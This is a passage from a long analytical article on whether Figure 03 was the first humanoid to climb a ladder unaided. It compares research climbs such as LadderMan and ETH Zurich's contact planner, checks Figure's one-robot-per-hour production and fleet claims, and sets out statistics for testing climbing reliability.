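Figure 03 could have climbed in a similar way, by replaying a fixed sequence with balance corrections. In the simulation, a robot doing this could climb a familiar ladder about half the time, which is often enough to film a successful climb. Engineers could probably improve on that rate by tuning the movements for one particular ladder, because the simulated rungs varied in size and shape even when the angle and spacing stayed the same. The experiment therefore does not rule out a blind climb by Figure 03, but it shows that a blind policy is a poor basis for climbing ladders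 in general.

### Speed

LadderMan took an average of 3.4 seconds per rung, compared with 3.2 seconds for people on the same three ladders. In the side-by-side comparison, the robot completed the six rungs in 19.3 seconds and the person in 18.2.

The human average comes from one man and one woman, and 3.2 seconds per rung is an unhurried pace. Older robots are a more informative comparison. Honda's 2016 robot took 10 seconds per rung and Gorilla-III took about six, although both climbed vertical ladders. Unlike HRP-2, the trained policy does not have to hold a stable posture before each step, so it can keep the body moving while a hand or foot is in the air.

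### What the robot could not do by itself

LadderMan climbed autonomously, but a demonstration on Zhao and colleagues' project page shows a person choosing the climbing direction with a keyboard.

The G1 also depended on an outside computer. Its onboard processor ran the climbing policy, but the stereo model ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The speed tests in *Fast-FoundationStereo* used a similar card from the previous generation. A robot on a tower or in a ship's hold could lose its connection to such a computer, and without good depth images LadderMan succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts. A robot with enough computing power on board, as Figure 03 probably has, would not need that connection.

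A person also controlled the arms remotely for the tasks at the top of the ladder, which included handing over a box from a high shelf. Zhao and colleagues published no success rates for these tasks.

The researchers first handed control to the operator through TWIST2, an existing system for controlling a whole humanoid remotely, but the robot often lost its balance after the handover. They then trained two networks to work together. One follows the operator's arm movements, while the other controls the legs and learns only to keep the robot steady on the rungs, however the arms move. This worked better because the operator no longer influenced the legs.

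If Figure used a separate policy for the ladder, the same risk would arise whenever the robot stepped off at the top, because it would have to switch back to its walking software at a height.

LadderMan's most important limit is the ladder's angle. Zhao and colleagues say they tested ladders at up to 75 degrees, but the steepest in their published results was 70 degrees in simulation and 69.2 degrees in reality. At such angles, a robot standing still barely needs to pull with its hands, if at all, which suited the G1 in the experiment because it had no dexterous hands to grip with.

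Mistakes are also less serious on a slanted ladder. Armstrong and colleagues recommend tilting ladders forward so that workers who lose a handhold do not fall backwards. A G1 that missed a rung with one hand might therefore have had time to try again. Of the two robots, only ANYmal climbed vertical ladders, and its hooks made it much easier to hold on firmly.

### A harder test on a step ladder

Ladder climbing was still not routine after LadderMan, even in simulation. Three months later, *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which a simulated G1 has to change a light bulb by itself. The robot must carry a step ladder to the right place, climb it, swap the bulbs and throw the old one away. The ladder is free-standing and can tip over. The benchmark divides the job into 12 parts, four of which involve climbing up or down.

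They tested GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot control model from NVIDIA with 3 billion parameters, without training it for the task. It completed none of the 12 parts. Its overall score, which includes partial credit, was 0.088 out of 1, compared with 0.086 for a robot commanded only to hold its standing posture. GR00T failed both to walk up to the new bulb and to climb, so the result is weak evidence about ladders in particular.

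The human operators' results are better evidence. The operators wore a virtual-reality headset and controlled the robot's arms directly, while a ready-made walking controller moved its legs in response to theirs. They completed all eight non-climbing parts at least ten times each, but none of the four climbing parts. The simulated robot could stand securely on the ladder when the researchers placed it there, so the difficulty was moving from one hold to the next.

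The failures support the view that Figure would have struggled to teach the climb through remotely controlled demonstrations, although the walking controller had not been made for ladders and an operator with better equipment might succeed. LadderMan avoided the problem because a person can easily climb a ladder in front of motion-capture cameras, and the robot can then practise in simulation.

### How far the results apply to Figure 03

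LadderMan makes Figure's climb easier to believe. It shows that a humanoid trained in simulation can learn to climb a leaning ladder from one recorded climb, with each expert trained on one graphics processor. Figure already trained System 0 in much the same way, on a larger scale. Since April, System 0 has also used a stereo model, and removing the one in LadderMan cut its successes from 22 to 5.

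The experiment also suggests that the April version of System 0 could not have climbed a ladder, and that Figure probably had to add training on ladders. The version of LadderMan without masking failed in every real attempt even though it had trained entirely on ladders, apparently because the rails looked unfamiliar. A network trained on staircases would also face unfamiliar rails, and it would have to learn what to do with its hands.

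Contact with the rungs may have been harder to simulate for Figure 03 than for the G1. Figure covers the robot in soft textiles and places foam of several densities where parts could pinch. When a padded shin presses against a rung, the padding compresses and the fabric may drag or slide, which is harder to simulate than contact between hard surfaces. The soft fingertips are also harder to simulate, but they can hold a rung more securely because they spread over it.

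The robots' proportions also change the task. A rung spacing of 25 cm is 19% of the G1's height but only 14% of Figure 03's, so each rung should be easier for the taller robot to reach. But its larger body has less room between the rails, and each limb has to hold more weight. LadderMan's success rates therefore can't be converted into an estimate for Figure 03.

The angle of Figure's ladder is unknown, and it matters more than any of this. If the ladder leaned at about 65 degrees, the G1 had already climbed similar ladders, and Figure's main challenge was probably to find the rungs and place the limbs accurately. If it was vertical, Figure 03 also had to hold itself on with its hands, with an estimated 150 N of force, which no G1 in these experiments had to do.

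## Whether Figure 03 was the first humanoid to climb a ladder unaided

Geekweek wrongly called Figure 03 the first humanoid to climb a ladder without human help. The date of the first such climb depends on what counts as help.

If "unaided" means only that no person steers the limbs, KAIST's DRC-Hubo climbed a ladder unaided before Figure 03 did. Its developers at the University of Illinois write that their software let the robot "autonomously mount, climb, and dismount" a ladder, and it reached the top of the ladder at the 2013 DARPA Trials. However, remote operators approved its steps, which would count as help under a stricter definition.

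HRP-2 climbed two rungs without such help in 2014. Nobody has published how many rungs Figure 03 climbed, which makes it hard to dismiss HRP-2's climb as too short.

The strictest reasonable test also requires the robot to find the rungs itself. Zhao and colleagues' Unitree G1 did this in June 2026, two months before Figure's video, while a person chose only whether it went up or down. The G1 relied on an outside computer, but that doesn't count as human help. Figure has not said what commands its own robot received, so it can't claim to have met a higher standard.

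In January, Figure called its dishwasher video the first demonstration of "such long horizon, end-to-end" control of a humanoid's whole body from camera images, a claim narrow enough to be defensible. Adcock's sentence about the ladder contains no similar claim.

The table compares the humanoid climbs. It leaves out Gorilla-III and WAREC-1, which were not humanoids in the usual sense. It includes a later climb by another G1, which *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presented in October.

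| Robot | Year | Ladder angle | Hands used | Vision in the loop | Learned or planned | People's part | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC-Hubo | 2013 | 60° | Yes | Only through the operators | Planned | Approved steps remotely | 1 of 2 at the Trials |
| S-One | 2013 | 60° | No | Not described | Probably planned | Remote operators | 1 of 1 at the Trials |
| HRP-2 | 2014 | 90° | Yes | No | Planned | None for two rungs | None |
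| Honda's experimental robot | 2015 | 90° | Yes | Apparently not | Planned | None described | None |
| E2-DR | 2017 | 90° | Yes | Not described | Planned | None described | None |
| G1, Zhao and colleagues | June 2026 | 65–69° | Yes, without fingers | Yes, depth camera | Learned | Chose up or down | 22 of 30 |
| Figure 03 | August 2026 | Unknown | Yes, but load unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No steering, according to Figure; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
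| G1, He and colleagues | October 2026 | Leaning | Yes | Yes, lidar | Learned | Set a goal position | 92.5% on simulated courses |

The list is probably incomplete, because robot makers, including those in China and Japan, often post short videos without publishing a paper. A single earlier video could disprove the claim that Figure 03 was first.

### The October climb by ETH Zurich and Apple

He and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and Apple, published too late to challenge Figure's claim to be first, though they may have filmed their climbs earlier. They used a single policy for the ladder climb as well as for stairs, stepping stones, crawling, vaulting over a wall and getting up after a fall.

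The policy has two parts. A *contact planner* chooses where each of nine body parts (the hands, elbows, knees, feet and pelvis) should next touch something, based on the terrain. A second network, the *tracker*, computes the joint movements needed to make those contacts. On a ladder, the planner might choose a rung for the right hand and no contact for the elbows, and the tracker would determine the path of the arm.

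The planner looks up to 1.5 seconds ahead and selects from 187 measured points around the robot. It therefore can't aim a hand at empty air, although it could still choose the floor behind the rungs. In training, each point received credit according to its distance *d* from where a successful climber had actually made contact:

*w* = exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

The researchers set *σ* to 10 cm. Before the software scales the credits to add up to one, a point on target scores 1, a point 10 cm away scores 0.61, and a point on the next rung, 25 cm away, scores 0.04. The planner thus learns to tell one rung from the next but isn't treated as completely wrong when the nearest measured point lies slightly off a thin bar.

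The robot finds the rungs with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its software builds an elevation map with cells 3 cm wide, the kind of map that Zhao and colleagues thought poorly suited to ladders. Close up, the pulses can pass a rung that is already on the map and hit the floor below, and an ordinary map would then replace the rung with the floor. To prevent this, He and colleagues added a rule that usually discards a new point if it is more than 15 cm below a height already recorded with high confidence.

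The method works for leaning ladders but probably not for vertical ones, because the map keeps only the highest point in each cell. Seen from above, rungs 25 cm apart on a 65-degree ladder are about 10.6 cm apart, or three to four cells. At 85 degrees they are 2.2 cm apart, which is less than one cell. On a vertical ladder, the other rungs are directly below the top one, so only the top rung would appear on the map.

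In one demonstration, the real G1 walked to a ladder, climbed it and jumped down from the platform at the top without anyone switching it between skills. In others, it freed a stuck knee and resumed climbing after slipping off a rung. These recoveries are real progress, since HRP-2's trial had ended when its knee cover caught and a motor cut out. The released footage of Figure 03 shows no comparable recovery.

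The 92.5% in the table is an average over eight simulated obstacle courses, only some of which include a ladder, so it is less informative about ladders than it seems. The researchers also switched off sensor noise and delays for the test. The earlier system they used for comparison averaged 58.8%. A more relevant result is for obstacles with only a few separate holds for hands and feet, such as ladders. Letting the robot practise on randomly generated obstacles, as well as those in the human recordings, raised simulated success on these obstacles by 54.8 percentage points.

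This took 13.2 minutes of motion data and about five days of training, equivalent to roughly 16 days on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Many robotics laboratories could afford that, so it is quite possible that somebody trained a humanoid to climb a ladder before August 2026 and never published it.

### KAIST's second attempt at ladders

KAIST was planning a new ladder climber about a year before Figure's video. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Independently Develops Lower Body Platform for Next-Generation Humanoid Robots* reports that by September 2025 a team led by Haewon Park had built a humanoid's legs and trained a controller for them by reinforcement learning in simulation. The legs could run at 3.25 m/s and get over height differences of more than 30 cm. The team's next goals were to run at 4 m/s, get over height differences of 40 cm and climb ladders.

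By October 2026 the robot had an upper body, but it is unclear whether it had climbed anything. *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다* (정, 2026) previewed a KAIST event on 13 October at which Park's team would present a humanoid able to carry at least 15 kg. A week later, the team's robot appeared at a parliamentary audit at KAIST. It was 180 cm tall and weighed 72.5 kg, according to *황정아 의원, 국감장서 KAIST 휴머노이드 소개…문워크 춤도* (박, 2026). A member of parliament pushed it to demonstrate its balance, and it moonwalked out of the hall.

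Neither report mentions a ladder. KAIST had reason on both occasions to show the robot's best abilities, so the team had probably not reached its goal, though a laboratory climb could have gone unreported.

KAIST had reason to set itself a goal it had already reached in 2013. DRC-Hubo's climb depended on a plan made for that robot's limbs and for a known ladder, and little of it would carry over to a new machine with a learned controller. For the same reason, earlier climbs by other robots did not make Figure 03's climb easy.

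### Narrower claims that might survive

The easiest claim to defend is that Figure 03 was the first humanoid with five-fingered hands to climb a ladder unaided. HRP-2 had grippers, E2-DR had simple hands for tools and rungs, and the G1 of Zhao and colleagues had no dexterous hands. The G1 of He and colleagues came later, and its policy controlled only 23 joints. That is six fewer than Zhao and colleagues' G1 had without dexterous hands, so the policy probably moved no fingers.

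Honda's 2015 experimental robot is the one to check. Honda based it on ASIMO, which had five-fingered hands, but the climbing version's hands may have been different. DRC-Hubo also had fingers, so the claim would depend on the exact number of fingers.

Even if the claim were well founded, it would mean little unless the fingers bore some of the load. Figure would have to publish the forces on the hands, or at least the ladder's angle, to show that they did.

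**The first with all its computing on board.** Figure 03 probably had all its computing on board, but this is unconfirmed. The claim must also be limited to climbs guided by the robot's own view of the ladder. Older robots did not need to process images to follow a planned climb, and one of Honda's may already have carried all the computers it needed.

With that restriction, the claim is plausible. Zhao and colleagues ran their stereo model on a graphics card outside the robot. The lidar mapping by He and colleagues did run on the robot, in under 30 milliseconds per scan, but they published it in October. Figure could support its claim by repeating the climb with the robot's wireless connection off and releasing the computer logs.

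**Figure 03 was not the first robot in series production to climb a ladder.** Figure describes it as the company's first robot designed from the start for high-volume manufacture, but the unmodified G1 that climbed in June was also a commercial product. In 설 (2026), *사람처럼 뛰고 돈다"…대학 연구팀이 만든 'K-휴머노이드' 현장[르포]*, a Korean official who oversees robotics research funding says that many university laboratories have a G1.

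Whether Figure 03 was **the first humanoid to climb a ladder under a general-purpose control model** depends on facts that only Figure has. Helix 02 controls the whole body, but that does not mean it can handle many tasks, and Figure may have trained a separate network for the ladder.

Proving the claim would require showing that the same network, with the same parameters, both climbed the ladder and did something quite different, such as loading a dishwasher. Figure has published no such proof. An uncut video of the robot doing both would help, but it could not rule out an automatic switch between networks, so Figure would also have to disclose which networks were running.

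If Figure could show this, it might well have been first. The G1 policy of June could only climb ladders. He and colleagues reviewed two other recent systems for teaching humanoids a range of movements and found no demonstration of ladder climbing or similar tasks in either, though they caution that this doesn't mean the systems can't do it. Their own policy is the best-documented general policy that climbs ladders, but it only moves the robot to a chosen position. Unlike Helix, it doesn't follow spoken instructions or handle objects.

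### The best case for calling the climb new

The best argument for Figure is that Figure 03 may be the first full-sized humanoid to climb a ladder under learned control. The earlier full-sized humanoids in the table climbed by following plans, and the G1, which learned to climb, is only 1.3 m tall.

Almost any climb can be called a first if enough conditions are added, so each condition should make the task harder or the result more useful. Learned control meets that test because it can let a robot cope with ladders that nobody has measured for it. Size does too. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg, against about 35 kg for the G1, and is a third taller, so in the same posture its joints need to supply roughly 2.3 times the torque. A full-sized robot can also reach the shelves, valves and light fittings that people use ladders for. Being in series production, by contrast, doesn't make the climb harder.

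This version of the claim is reasonable but unproven. Figure probably used a learned policy but has not confirmed it, and an earlier video from another company could still turn up. Climbing a leaning ladder would also be a modest advance, because training in simulation had already worked for the G1, and Figure would have applied a similar approach to a larger robot with better hands.

The climb would be much more important if the ladder was vertical, because none of the humanoids in the table is known to have climbed a vertical ladder using learned control. On a vertical ladder, the hands have to keep the robot from falling backwards.

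## Figure's claim to build one robot per hour

Reports on the ladder video also repeated Figure's claim that it builds one robot per hour. Figure had announced that rate on 29 April 2026, three months before the climb, in the same update as the camera-guided version of System 0. The rate describes how fast the factory could work that spring. Adcock's statements that autumn are a better guide to how many robots the company went on to build.

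### The numbers from April

Figure said its BotQ factory went from building one Figure 03 a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and had delivered more than 350 in total. The factory had over 150 networked workstations and over 50 inspection points, and each finished robot had to pass more than 80 functional tests.

Figure calls this a 24-fold improvement, which is correct only if the factory runs day and night. If it runs eight hours a day, going from one robot per day to one per hour is an eightfold increase.

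The delivery total offers a rough check. If daily output grows by a constant percentage from *a* to *b*, its average over the period is

(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b* / *a*)

Growth from 1 to 24 robots a day gives an average of 7.2, or about 870 robots in 120 days. That is more than twice the number Figure had delivered since it began making the model. Growth from 1 to 8 per working day gives an average of 3.4, or about 290 robots over the 86 working days in that period. Eight-hour days therefore fit the delivery total much better, although a sudden jump in output in the last few weeks could also explain it.

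The *first-pass yield* at the end of the line, meaning the share of robots that passed the final tests without rework, was over 80%. Abdullahi described this as the share that pass final inspection, but a robot that fails can still pass after a repair, so Figure doesn't necessarily scrap the rest. A yield of 80% also doesn't require bad workmanship, because each robot goes through so many tests. If the 80 tests were independent, an average pass rate of 99.72% on each would produce that yield, because 0.9972⁸⁰ is about 0.80. To raise the yield to 95%, Figure would need a pass rate of 99.94% on each test.

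Figure does not specify whether its rate of one robot per hour counts all the robots that reach the final tests or only those that pass. If it counts all of them, 40 robots reach the tests in a 40-hour week, and up to eight of those go back for more work.

The battery line had a first-pass yield of 99.3% and had shipped over 500 packs. Figure had also made over 9,000 actuators, the motor units that move the joints, in more than ten types. *BotQ*, Figure's announcement of the factory, described a supply chain for 100,000 robots or 3 million actuators, which is 30 per robot. At that ratio, 350 robots would need 10,500 actuators. Figure may count some actuators separately, such as those in the hands, or the final design may use fewer. Either way, the actuator total makes it unlikely that Figure had built many more than 350 robots.

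### A robot designed for moulds

According to The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025), Figure announced BotQ in March 2025 after spending eight months on the manufacturing process. Its engineers had timed every step of building Figure 02 and found that the number of parts and the way Figure made them accounted for most of the assembly time.

Figure 02 was a prototype, and computer-controlled machines cut many of its parts from solid metal. This suits a design that changes every month, because a new part needs only a new program, but cutting is slow. For Figure 03, the company switched to injection moulding, die casting, metal injection moulding and stamping, which use a steel mould or die to shape each part in one go. Some parts that had spent over a week on a cutting machine now took under 20 seconds. Engineers also merged neighbouring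 parts to save the time needed to join them.

Moulds are expensive, so they pay off only when a company makes many robots. For example, a $60,000 mould that saves $300 per robot pays for itself after 200 robots. Figure has not published what its moulds cost or how much they save per robot. *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, by the technology writer Koetsier, reports that Figure 03's components cost 90% less than Figure 02's. Koetsier's later *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) applies the same percentage to the whole robot. These claims differ because a robot's full cost also includes assembly, testing and repairs.

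Figure assembles the actuators, hands, batteries and complete robots itself but buys many of the parts. The robot uses more than three dozen kinds of purchased goods, some of which need special processes such as motor winding. By April 2026, Figure had checked hundreds of suppliers against its inspection criteria. A bad part is easiest to deal with on delivery, because reaching it inside a finished robot may take hours.

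Figure's own software links the workstations and records which parts went into each robot and how each component performed in tests. If a batch of gearboxes is faulty, the company can find the robots that contain them and recall only those.

Machines do some of the work. One greases the gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun, and another picks up, scans and tests battery cells. In 2025 Figure promised that its humanoids would help build other humanoids before the year ended. The April 2026 update does not mention any humanoids doing so.

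At the end of the line, robots go through a *burn-in*, a period of hard use meant to expose early failures before they leave the factory. They squat, do shoulder presses and jog, repeating the exercises thousands of times. If the burn-in included 2,000 squats and 2,000 presses at three seconds each, those two exercises alone would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A factory finishing one robot per hour would then need room to test at least four robots at once, and more room for robots that have to repeat the burn-in.

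### Cycle time and yearly output

Figure wrote in April that it had "successfully demonstrated" the one-hour cycle time its production targets required. A *cycle time* is the interval between finished units while a line is running, so each robot can take much longer than an hour to build. If a robot spends 40 working hours between the first workstation and the last test, the line must have 40 robots in progress to finish one every hour.

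A company can demonstrate a cycle time in one good week, with every part in stock and every workstation staffed. Over a year, late parts, breakdowns, design changes and possibly idle nights slow production. Figure's wording was inconsistent, because the same update also mentions "our new hourly cadence". Abdullahi went further, writing that the factory "now pumps out a new robot every hour".

The table gives the yearly output at one robot per hour for three working schedules. It also gives the cycle times needed to reach two capacities that Figure has stated. The company said in 2025 that BotQ's first line could make 12,000 robots a year. Modern Robotics reports that in November 2026 Adcock gave the factory's full rate as about 40,000 a year.

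| Schedule | Robots a year at one per hour | Cycle time for 12,000 a year | Cycle time for 40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour shift a week | 2,080 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Two 40-hour shifts a week | 4,160 | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Day and night, all year | 8,760 | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |

One robot per hour, without a pause, would come to 8,760 a year, short of 12,000. In a February interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), Adcock put the rate at one robot every three hours and expected one every 30 minutes within a few months. April's rate was three times the February rate and half the forecast.

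At the rate stated in February, one robot every three hours, BotQ would have built about 53 robots that month by working eight hours a day on its 20 weekdays, or 224 by running day and night all month. Koetsier estimated February's shipments at 60, which again suggests that the factory ran close to one ordinary shift, though he may have drawn on the same statements by Adcock.

### How many robots Figure has built

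Koetsier also estimated about 150 shipments for all of 2025, 120 for March 2026 and "potentially" 240 for April. The April number looks too high. Subtracting the February and March robots from the 350 that Figure had delivered leaves about 170 for April, even if it had built no Figure 03 before February. That would be about eight robots per weekday in April up to the announcement, or one an hour for one shift. The factory may therefore have sustained the new rate for a few weeks in the spring, at best.

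Some reports date the next milestone, the 1,000th Figure 03, to 24 July. Adcock confirmed the number at a company meeting he publicised on X in early November, but Koetsier's summary of the meeting gives no date for the robot. The July date is therefore unconfirmed, and the average depends heavily on it.

| Date of the 1,000th robot | Days since 29 April | Average per day | Average per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
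| 24 July, as reported | 86 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| 6 November, the latest possible | 191 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Both rows assume that Figure built 650 robots after the April announcement. If the July date is right, BotQ would have sustained the hourly rate for about ten and a half hours every weekday for three months, which is more than one shift. If the 1,000th robot appeared only in November, the factory ran at that rate for the equivalent of less than five hours a day. Neither average is close to the 24 robots a day that a casual reader would take "one per hour" to mean.

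Some evidence counts against the July date, or at least against a steady pace afterwards. At 7.6 a day, Figure would have built about 1,800 robots by the company meeting, and Adcock would presumably have announced a higher number than 1,000. In an interview published ten days later, he said that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus. That is the latest count available in early December 2026. Extending the two averages to 5 December gives totals of about 2,000 and 1,100, and the actual number is probably between them.

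Either total would be low compared with Figure's plans. Sourcery's spring 2026 interview, *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, reports that the company planned to build thousands of robots that year. Output had reached a record in March, and Figure aimed to triple it by May. Based on Koetsier's estimate for March, the target would have been 360 robots a month, but even the faster average in the table is only 230. The monthly doubling Koetsier described also ended, since two more doublings from his April figure would have taken the total past 1,000 well before the end of June.

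The shortfall may have been a choice. Adcock told Sourcery that humanoids are "not a manufacturing problem" but an intelligence problem, and a company that believes this has little reason to build large numbers of robots that can't yet do enough. Figure had also finished designing its next model, Figure 04, by November, so every Figure 03 it builds now will soon be an old model.

### Output at other companies

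According to Koetsier, Figure's Chinese rival AgiBot shipped 5,000 units in three months, or about 55 a day. That is seven times Figure's faster average and 16 times the slower one. Even running day and night at one robot per hour, BotQ would have made fewer than 2,200 in the same time.

The comparison is rough because Koetsier does not specify which models AgiBot's total includes, and a small or simple robot is quicker to build than a large one with complex hands. In the February interview, Adcock argued that Chinese robots lacked five-fingered hands and said that the Chinese company Unitree gave its robots too little computing power to run Helix. He is a competitor, so his claims need independent confirmation, but differences like these would make unit counts misleading. AgiBot's total still shows that one humanoid per hour was not an exceptional rate for the industry in 2026.

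Figure's own earlier target is a stricter standard. IoT World Today quotes Adcock as describing, in early 2025, "a path to 100,000 robots over the next four years" through BMW and a second large customer. Meeting that target requires an average of 25,000 robots a year. After almost half of the four years, Figure had built one or two per cent of the 100,000.

### What "delivered" means

Most of the 350 robots that BotQ had delivered by April went to other parts of Figure rather than to customers. Figure's update lists four destinations: its own research and development groups, data collection, work on housework, and the development of commercial uses. Figure has not published the number of robots in each group.

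Adcock's November statement indicates that most of the robots stayed on Figure's campus, which has 700 to 800 staff and well over a thousand robots. If Figure has built between 1,100 and 2,000 of the current model, at least half are probably still there, and possibly nearly all.

This is a normal way to use robots that are still in development. But Koetsier's headline about "doubling deliveries" could lead readers to think customers were receiving twice as many robots every month. Modern Robotics names two customers, BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands. In the spring, Adcock told Sourcery that a larger batch would go to several commercial customers during the year, and he could place many more if the robots were ready for the work.

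The dispute over Figure's work at BMW is a reason to ask for numbers. In February 2025 Adcock wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune (2025) asked the carmaker, a spokesperson said that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at a time, outside production hours. Figure may have rotated several robots through the plant, but most readers would take a fleet "performing" operations to mean more than one robot working at once.

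### Does a larger fleet improve the AI?

Figure's main argument for building so many robots before it can sell them is that they improve its AI. The April update calls each robot "a data-collection engine". In early 2025, Adcock had also said that high volumes would lower costs and help with AI data collection.

The argument is sound for finding faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation. One robot working eight hours a day would run for almost three and a half years, on average, before showing it. A fleet of 350 would show it every three or four days, and a fleet of 1,000 almost daily. Figure says its larger fleet has revealed failures that it didn't see with a smaller one, which is easy to believe given this arithmetic.

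A bigger fleet also takes up more of the engineers' time because it has more faults to attend to. Adcock told Sourcery that Figure 01 ran for about an hour before a fault, Figure 02 had one about once a day, and Figure 03 has faults weekly. If he meant that each robot has one fault a week, a fleet of 350 has 50 a day and a fleet of 1,000 has about 140. He acknowledged that the total number of faults was rising as the fleet grew.

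The evidence that fleet data makes Helix more capable is much weaker. In April, Figure wrote that "our capabilities are growing with fleet size" and gave the camera-guided System 0 as its example. But Figure trained that controller in simulation, so it could have achieved the same result with a fleet of ten robots.

For household tasks, Figure relies heavily on recordings of people. According to Koetsier, its Index collection contained 37.5 million videos by November and was growing by 81 minutes of footage every second, or about 117,000 hours a day. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would record 8,000 hours, about one-fifteenth as much.

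Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots succeeded in household trials about six times as often with this human data as without it. This is the largest improvement Figure has measured, and it supports the idea that more data helps. But the data came from people with cameras, and their number does not depend on how many robots BotQ builds.

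The type of data matters as well as the number of hours. Unlike a video of a person folding a towel, a robot's own recordings include the forces in its fingers and the commands that move its arm. Adcock said in February that training data has to match what Helix senses and does, which ordinary recordings of people do not. One hour of robot recordings might therefore be as useful as many hours of video, and only robot recordings show the robot's own mistakes.

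Figure could measure this by training the same model with and without its robots' recordings, as it did with the human data, but it has not published such a comparison. Adcock's statements suggest that the fleet has not yet solved the data shortage. In February he called data the main obstacle and planned to spend at least $100 million on it during the year. By September the fleet was several times larger, but he still described Figure as "largely constrained by data and compute" when it signed an initial $3.5 billion deal for computing power. The company's need for data may have grown faster than its fleet.

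More robots also make it quicker to find out whether a new version of Helix is better than the last. The Helix 2.5 tests had a 56% success rate over 420 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so a small improvement could easily be luck. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,500 trials. At ten trials per robot per day, that would take ten robots about three months and 100 robots less than ten days.

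The fleet probably helped the ladder climb most by letting Figure risk falls. Even after training in simulation, a robot had to try a real ladder for the first time, and a company that builds several robots a day can afford to break one. It can also film many attempts, so one successful clip is weaker evidence of reliability than the same clip would be from a laboratory with a single robot.

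## What a useful test of a ladder-climbing robot would measure

TechRepublic suggested that a climbing robot might work in factories and warehouses, on construction sites and in maintenance jobs. An employer there would pay for the task at the top of the ladder, such as closing a valve or replacing a light fitting, and would need to know how often the robot finishes it, how much help it needs and what happens if it falls. The employer couldn't learn this from a video of one climb, but could learn most of it from a few days of testing.

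### Legs, wheels and fixed cameras

Whether a robot should climb at all depends on the alternatives. In a separate post, which Humanoid.guide quotes, Adcock called wheeled robots "an utter dead end" and argued that legs are better suited to buildings made for people. Stairs and ladders are the best evidence for his view. But most factory and warehouse floors are flat, and there a low, wide base with wheels stays upright when its motors are off, uses no energy to balance and can carry heavy loads.

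BMW, one of Figure's customers, uses both humanoids and wheeled machines. BMW Group (2026) describes a job at its South Carolina plant in which Figure 03 sorts parts into a trolley. An automated tugger train or a transport robot then takes the parts to the assembly workers, so wheeled machines cover the longest part of the journey.

Wheeled machines can also work at height. An arm on a scissor lift has a level platform under it and doesn't need to hold on. If the only reason to climb a ladder is to read a gauge or look for a leak, a fixed camera can do that every minute without any risk of falling.

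A climbing robot makes more sense where there are many ladders and each needs only an occasional visit. Suppose a plant has 200 gauges at the tops of ladders, each read once a week. The plant could install and maintain 200 cameras, or one robot could make 40 climbs every weekday. Unlike a camera, the robot could also close a valve when a reading looked wrong. A climbing robot could also be useful in a ship's hold or on a mast, where a lift may not fit.

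Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that a wheeled robot "excels indoors", while a humanoid may do better on uneven terrain. Google supplies control software for several types of robot, so this view suits its business, just as Adcock's suits his. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is wary of the hype about humanoids, points out that factories have used computer-controlled arms with very simple hands for sixty years, and that the case for humanoids depends on one machine replacing many specialised ones.

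In the fairest comparison, testers would give the same job to a humanoid, a lift and, if the job only requires looking, a camera. They would work out the cost per completed job for each, including the wages of anyone who has to stand by.

### What a few successful climbs can show

One filmed success rules out only success rates below about 5%, by the usual statistical convention of rejecting a hypothesis only if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. A robot that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first one.

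Even that assumes the company filmed one attempt. If it filmed *n* attempts and published the best, a robot with a success rate of *p* would produce at least one good take with a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a robot that succeeds one time in five, ten attempts give an 89% chance of a good take.

Several successes in a row can mislead in the same way if the company decides when to stop. A robot that succeeds in 80% of its climbs will need about 42 attempts, on average, to get ten successes in a row. The company could then truthfully announce those ten successes. Testers can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and publishing every result.

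An honest count still leaves a lot of uncertainty when it is small. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. LadderMan succeeded in nine of ten attempts on its best ladder, which gives an interval of 0.79 ± 0.19. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%, and a rate of 60% would be useless for most work.

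| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 86% to 93% |

Showing that failures are rare takes many attempts. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing *n* climbs without a failure. This chance drops below 5% at 299 climbs, so about 300 climbs without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one climb fails, the total needed rises to about 470.

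A 1% failure rate would still be far too high for the plant with 200 gauges, because at 40 climbs a day the robot would fail about once every two and a half days. Keeping failures to about one a year would require a rate of about 0.01%, and proving that rate would take 30,000 climbs without a failure. At five minutes each, those climbs would take 2,500 hours. One robot would need more than a year of eight-hour workdays, but 100 robots could finish in 25 hours each. Figure has more than a thousand robots on its campus, so it could run this test more easily than almost anyone else.

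These calculations assume that the climbs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. Three hundred climbs by one robot on one dry ladder in one afternoon would show very little about how well it would climb a wet ladder in the dark.

### A test in 300 climbs

Humanoid.guide named repeated runs, varied ladders and full disclosure of how autonomous the robot was as the most useful next evidence. A test could cover the following conditions:

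| Condition | Settings | Reason to vary it |
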